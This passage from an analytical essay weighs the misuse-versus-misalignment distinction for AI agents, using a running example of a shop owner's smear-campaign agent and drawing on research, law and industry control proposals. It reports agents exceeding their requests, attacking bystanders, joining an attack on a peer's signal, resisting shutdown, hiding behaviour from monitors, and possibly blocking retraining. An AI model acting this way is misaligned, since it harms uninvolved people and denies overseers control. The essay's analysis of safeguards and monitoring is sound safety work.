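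Qu and colleagues answer that central control can make self-sustaining agents rarer but cannot rule them out. That is probably right, though rarity matters a great deal in estimating how much harm to expect. Other people can each stop only part of an agent's campaign. The review site can delete the reviews, the email company can close the mailbox and the model's host can close the account, but none of them sees the whole campaign. They also have to notice it. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Many of those incidents were deepfakes and frauds rather than runaway agents, so the figure is better evidence of how seldom people step in than of how well agents resist.

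The sceptic therefore has a strong case that agents won't survive for years, but a weaker one that they won't do harm. An agent needs to keep running outside its user's control only long enough to do the damage. The shop owner's agent has $300 and no income, so at $40 a day it would run out of money on the eighth day even if nobody intervened, but the bookkeeper's clients would already have the article by then.

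## Where the distinction between misuse and misalignment is useful

After the shop owner's agent has run out of money, the company that hosts the model still has to decide whether to close an account or repair the model. The bookkeeper's lawyer wants to know whom to sue, and an insurer wants to know what to charge the next person who runs such an agent. Classifying the article as misuse or misalignment helps some of them more than others, and at least one researcher would drop both labels.

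### The case for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo made this case as a provocation in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI. He said that the other speakers at the event disagreed about whether there are three or four types of AI risk, but that they all included misuse and misalignment.

Ngo argues that people have used AI as a tool, but as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly consist of telling it to do something autonomously. After that, he argues, the process will look much the same as if the agent had gone wrong without any such order, "except for the very first bit". He doubts that cases should be classified by whether someone gave the order.

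He also argues in the talk that researchers who try hard to prevent misuse end up doing much of the work needed to address misalignment.

| Work against misalignment | Similar work against misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI does | Monitoring what users do with an AI |
| Detecting a model that behaves well until it switches to a different aim | Detecting a backdoor, an input that makes a model's behaviour change radically |
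| Stopping one AI from sending another a message that makes it do harm | Stopping a person from doing the same with a jailbreak |

The July incident at OpenAI fits the last row well. An agent that had been holding back joined the attack after another agent posted "GO", and a person could have sent the same message.

Ngo thinks that who is involved matters more for policy than whether a human or an AI had the bad idea. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and states will have capable AI whatever the rules on publishing it. Someone who worries mainly about states might therefore want more open models, because they help defenders. People usually discuss biological weapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists get a freely available model, which is a reason to restrict such models. A misaligned model also poses a different problem depending on whether it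 runs on one server in the Bahamas, has been deployed by a company to a million people, or runs throughout a major military.

Ngo would replace misuse and misalignment with a single category, the "misaligned coalition", which is a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, such as a terrorist group or a law-breaking corporation. It may be unclear whether the humans or the AIs are in charge, but he thinks most technical and policy work can proceed without finding out. He has no detailed classification of coalitions, but he arranges them by size, because people who fear small ones worry about AI spreading too widely and people who fear large ones worry about too few people controlling it. He hopes a shared category will keep these two camps from splitting the field.

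The definition leaves out the shop owner, who wants to hurt a competitor and is not grabbing power. The definition could easily be widened to cover any serious wrongdoing. The larger difficulty is that a coalition needs something like a common purpose, and the owner and the agent shared one only when it came to the reviews. Someone who wants to stop the campaign needs to know who is in charge, because that determines whether persuading the owner would be enough.

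### Preventing harm

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep misuse and misalignment as separate categories so that each corresponds to a set of remedies. In misuse, the user is the adversary, so the developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of the user's reach. It protects the weights from theft, trains the model to refuse, limits risky abilities to vetted customers, and monitors for attempts to get around these safeguards. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary, so the developer needs to be able to judge the model's work even when the model is more capable than its judges, and to train it in a way that still holds in unfamiliar situations. If that fails, the developer has to contain the model.

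Misuse and misalignment need different remedies. Suppose a company has a million customers who each give an agent ten tasks a day. If one customer in 10,000 is a crook, the company can close those 100 accounts. If instead the model does something reckless in one task out of 10,000, there will be 1,000 incidents a day, nearly all of them on the accounts of honest customers. Closing those accounts would not make the remaining customers any safer, but improving the model would.

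The company that hosts the shop owner's model should therefore ask whether the agent would have done something similar for an honest user. MJ Rathbun apparently did, for a user who wanted bugs fixed. If the model has that tendency, closing the owner's account won't remove it for other users. For mixed cases, Shah and colleagues recommend using measures against both misuse and misalignment, but they add that some combinations may need their own measures, which they leave to future work. A case where a malicious user installs a persona that also shuts that user out is a good candidate for such measures.

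The two lists overlap, as Ngo would expect. DeepMind's plan for containing a misaligned model treats it as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security, and relies on monitoring and limited access, which also defend against bad users. But a measure that works against one adversary can be useless against the other, depending on who controls it. For example, a spending limit that the shop owner sets will restrain an agent that strays, but not the owner, who can raise it.

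### A remedy that makes the other problem worse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that several standard measures against misalignment may even help people misuse AI. For example, developers commonly train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. This makes it more helpful and more honest, and so more useful to anyone with a harmful plan. Training the model to be harmless counteracts this, but a jailbreak can remove the harmlessness and leave the helpfulness intact.

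They find support for this argument in "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022), which introduced a variant of the method in which a language model supplies the ratings. The paper acknowledges that this variant makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, whatever the creators intend. Another technique changes a model's internal activity directly, and can, for instance, make the model more honest or less honest. Anyone who can send a model text can try a jailbreak, but changing its internal activity requires access to its weights, which outsiders have only if someone publishes or steals them.

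Corrigibility has the same drawback. If people can correct an agent's goals, they can also replace good goals with bad ones. A more corrigible agent would have let the shop owner call off the campaign on Wednesday, but the owner could also have aimed it at the rival more easily on Monday.

Combining misuse and misalignment into one category could hide a shift from one to the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 malicious users get an agent to work for them. Each intends 10 units of harm, and the agent does 50 more that the user didn't intend. The developer then trains the agent to follow its user's wishes more closely, which cuts the unintended harm to 5 units per user. But the more dependable agent attracts more malicious users, and their number rises to 400. Total harm is still 6,000 units, but the intended harm has risen from 1,000 units to 4,000.

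| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users who succeed | 100 | 400 |
| Harm they intended | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Harm they did not intend | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 6,000 |

The training cut misalignment by more than half but quadrupled misuse, so a developer that tracked only the total would conclude that it had made no difference. The developer could keep the gain by pairing the training with tighter checks on customers. Nobody knows how many extra criminals a more obedient agent attracts, so this example shows only that the effect could be large enough to matter.

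Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion about far more capable future systems speculative, and say only that the tradeoff might exist in a milder form today. They also think autonomy affects the risks of misuse and misalignment differently. A very capable agent with a settled aim of resisting misuse might be hard to misuse. Autonomy makes each misuse of a weaker agent more severe, because the agent can keep pursuing a dangerous goal by itself.

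Training an agent to refuse without resisting might ease the tradeoff. Such an agent could openly decline to write the fake reviews, but it would never lie about what it was doing or prevent anyone from stopping or retraining it. Critics reply that refusing will be harder to distinguish from resisting once AI systems do most of the work of training their successors, because an AI that declines to help retrain itself may in practice block the retraining. This concern is reasonable for AI companies, but it has little relevance to an agent asked to run a smear campaign.

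Other measures seem to reduce one risk without increasing the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability, customer identity checks, and less racing between companies and between states. They also favour work on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under attack. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it lets more people misuse the model but also lets more researchers study it and keeps power from concentrating. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the social measures deserve more weight than narrow technical ones. If they are right, legislators can often treat the two risks together, while engineers have more reason to separate them.

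### Detecting harm

A monitor that watches an agent's actions can flag harmful ones regardless of whose idea they were. An article accusing a private person of theft, sent to her clients, is equally suspicious whether the owner ordered it or the agent came up with it. A monitor that reads only the user's requests will often miss such actions. Rathbun's user, for example, asked for bug fixes, and Andrew asked about a gym class. Ngo's advice is right for monitoring, and a company that built separate alarms for bad users and bad agents would waste effort and might miss cases that trigger neither.

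The distinction helps a host decide whom to tell when an agent triggers an alarm. Warning the shop owner about the fake reviews would tip off the person who ordered them, but warning the owner about the article may reach the one person who both wants to stop the agent and knows where it is running. If the host can't tell which case it is dealing with, pausing the agent before asking questions is right in both, provided the host is able to pause it.

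The choice of monitor also depends on whether the user or the model is under suspicion. The company can have another copy of the same model read the logs if only the user is suspect, but if the model is suspect, the copy may share its faults. Wijk and colleagues had this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse an attack in which it had taken part. Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained on what its monitor catches may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. Criminals learn to hide from monitors too, but what one learns does not automatically pass to every other user of the model.

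### Testing models

DeepMind tests for misuse in two steps. Researchers first measure whether a model has a dangerous ability. If it doesn't, they can argue that misuse is implausible and that no safeguards are needed. If it does, a separate team tries to get past the safeguards, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work, to make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might put in. The reasoning is that if the testers can't cause a stand-in for the harm, outsiders won't be able to cause the harm itself. Shah and colleagues themselves call this reasoning naive without further support, and say that more research is needed to connect the difficulty of an attack with the overall risk.

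This reasoning covers only harm that somebody is trying to cause. A tester who tries to get fake reviews from the agent and succeeds has found a flaw in the safeguards and can report it. The test does not check whether the agent would have gone on to ruin a bookkeeper, which the tester did not ask for.

The omission can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose testers try to jailbreak each model 1,000 times, each successful attempt causes 10 units of intended harm, and an agent that goes beyond its request causes another 1,000 units.

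| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 100 | 200 |
| Successes in which the agent goes beyond the request | 30 | 2 |
| Intended harm | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Excess harm | 30,000 | 2,000 |
| Total harm | 31,000 | 4,000 |

A test that stops when the model complies makes model A look twice as safe as the other model. If the testers let the agents keep running in an isolated simulation of the internet, they would find that A does nearly eight times as much damage.

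Tests for misalignment can also miss the shop owner's agent if they give a harmless task to a model with its normal safeguards. A fuller experiment would include agents with and without safeguards, and give some agents in each group a harmful goal and others a harmless one. Testers would then measure the harm to people the request never mentioned. If it was high in all four groups, they should attribute it to the model. If it rose only among jailbroken agents with a harmful goal, they would have found a combination that neither kind of test looks for. The distinction between misuse and misalignment is useful here for deciding what to vary, though it doesn't help decide which team should be responsible for the result.

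Such an experiment would be expensive, because testers need 299 runs in each group to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that happens in 1% of runs, and each run might last days. Asking a model a single harmful question costs far less, so it makes sense to start with that, but the lower cost doesn't justify skipping the longer runs.

### Assigning responsibility

Courts were holding people liable for harm they didn't intend long before AI. If a delivery driver runs someone over on the job, the employer may have to pay, even though the employer only wanted the parcel delivered. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, apply this tradition to software. They see a gap in the law, because liability often depends on the intentions of whoever did the harm. Present AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so the people who use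 them might escape liability.

Ayres and Balkin propose to close the gap in two ways. Courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and they should judge the people who design, maintain and use it by whether those people took reasonable care, regardless of what they intended. American law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind, as when a public figure sues for defamation, because fear of a lawsuit might otherwise keep people from saying true things. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect.

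People can then be responsible in several ways. Someone who has a program act on their behalf is responsible for what it does, much as an employer is responsible for what an employee does. Someone who supervises or trains it carelessly is responsible for that carelessness. A company that hosts a program for others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. Ayres and Balkin add that replacing a human helper with an AI should not reduce a person's duty. If the shop owner had hired a student to run the smear campaign, and the student had written the article, the bookkeeper would have a claim against the owner. On this view, her claim should be just as strong when the helper is software.

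In an example from Ayres and Balkin that is close to the owner's case, a user asks a language model to list someone's crimes, and the model invents some. They argue that anyone who asks for damaging material should know that a model may make it up, and should check it before publishing. In the bookkeeper's case, the owner didn't personally publish anything, since the agent posted the article and nobody read it first. It would be strange if that helped the owner, because the failure to check is the carelessness at issue.

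Even so, the owner didn't intend the article in the legal sense. Ayres and Balkin say that courts presume people intend the consequences of their acts, but the authority they cite, a standard summary of American tort law, covers consequences that a person knows are certain or substantially certain. The owner had no such knowledge about the bookkeeper. Liability for the article would have to rest on delegation or carelessness.

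Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section began as a bill called AB 316. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to none, and it became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (California, 2025).

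The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and it expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences. The same analysis notes that Californians were already responsible for injuries they cause deliberately or through a lack of ordinary care. The shop owner therefore can't use the defence that the agent caused the harm, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

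That defence would probably fail. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that it misplaces responsibility to accept developers' claims that a harm was unforeseeable because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. The article is about personal injury, but its reasoning also applies to the shop owner, who could foresee the kind of harm but not the victim.

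As in the Morris case, one can blame the owner for the whole article and still deny that the owner's intentions limited what the agent did. The legal rules on delegates rest on the same distinction. If helpers never went beyond what their employers intended, courts could rely on the rules on deliberate harm and would hardly need special rules for employers.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment still helps a court divide responsibility. A developer can't use its model's autonomy as a defense in California, but it can point out that the owner jailbroke the model. The owner can reply that the developer knew the model tended to attack bystanders and sold it anyway. Ayres and Balkin would hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse too, so the jailbreak alone would not clear the developer. Intent also affects punishment, since intentional and reckless computer damage carry different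 sentences.

All this assumes that somebody can find the owner. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that the law has recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. Each acted through human officeholders whom a court could locate, question and replace. An AI agent, by contrast, can act without any legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is responsible for it. Rajagopalan argues that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real difficulty is enforcement. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) also rejects personhood, and proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for the purposes of a particular rule. These factors could help a court with a known defendant, but Shambaugh still doesn't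 know the name of the person who ran MJ Rathbun.

### Estimating risk

The two categories cause the most problems when people use them to add up harm. An analyst could reasonably define misuse as harm that the user meant to cause, and adopt Narayanan and Kapoor's view that misalignment requires a user without bad intentions. The harm from the article about the bookkeeper would then fit neither category and be left out of the total, because the owner had bad intentions but didn't mean to cause that harm.

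The loss can be large. In the earlier example, 1,000 malicious users each intended 10 units of harm, but ten bad cases brought the actual total to 59,900. Suppose honest users also give the agent a million tasks, and these cause 10,000 units of accidental harm, an average of 0.01 per task.

| Source of harm | Units | Who counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious users, intended | 10,000 | The misuse team |
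| Malicious users, unintended | 49,900 | Nobody |
| Honest users, unintended | 10,000 | The misalignment team |

The teams together report 20,000 units of harm, but the true figure is 69,900. A safeguard that blocks half of all jailbreaks therefore appears to prevent 5,000 units, when on average it prevents 29,950, about six times as much. A developer working from the reported figures could easily reject it as too expensive. If both teams counted the middle row, they would overstate the total instead, which is a risk with DeepMind's categories because they overlap.

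DeepMind's method for estimating misuse could also lead people to overlook that row. Shah and colleagues describe working out how a bad actor might plausibly cause severe harm, which abilities the actor would need, and how much damage to expect. Someone who starts from the actor's plan will naturally write down the damage in the plan. They can also add what the agent might do beyond it, but they have to remember to.

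The best remedy is to treat the user's purpose and the agent's behaviour as separate inputs and list every combination in a table. Forecasters need both because they change for different reasons. The number of malicious users changes with prices, policing and access to models, while the agent's tendency to go too far can change suddenly with a new version of the model.

### Measures that apply whoever gave the order

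Some recent proposals do not try to identify the source of a bad action. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing agents to obey human laws. They have in mind agents that match human experts at computer work and could commit crimes with the same skill. A law-abiding agent would refuse to write the reviews and leave the bookkeeper alone, without having to work out what its owner wanted. But its obedience would be another trained safeguard, so a jailbreak might remove it along with the rest.

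In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code for its own models, which aims to keep humans in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). OpenAI's agents in July had impossible tasks and a user who meant no harm, so a model that reliably followed the second requirement would have failed the tasks and stopped. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, and a clear rule did not stop OpenAI's agents.

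In October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told companies to assume that any advanced model they use could be compromised, and to contain it from the start (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He said they should treat models like powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. That means giving a model an identity and limited privileges, logging what it does, and keeping these controls outside the model. An authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) adds that companies should not rely only on assurances from the model's maker.

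Nadella also sets out the principles that no model should check its own work, that every meaningful action should leave a record people can read and nobody can alter, and that companies should disclose failures to those affected. He wants models to show their reasoning too, but Constantin notes that he concedes this isn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to make a model's outputs reliably faithful.

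This is good advice for a company worried about its own agent. It covers a jailbreak by an employee, an instruction planted by an outsider and a fault in the model, and the company can stop the agent without knowing which of these it faces. The advice works less well for the shop owner's agent because the owner is the authorised person. If the owner had kept the controls, they could use them to stop the agent after reading the article, but the controls would not prevent the reviews, which the owner wanted.

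Someone other than the user has to limit the reviews. The review site, for example, can cap how much a new account posts, regardless of whether a person or an agent controls the account and what either intended.
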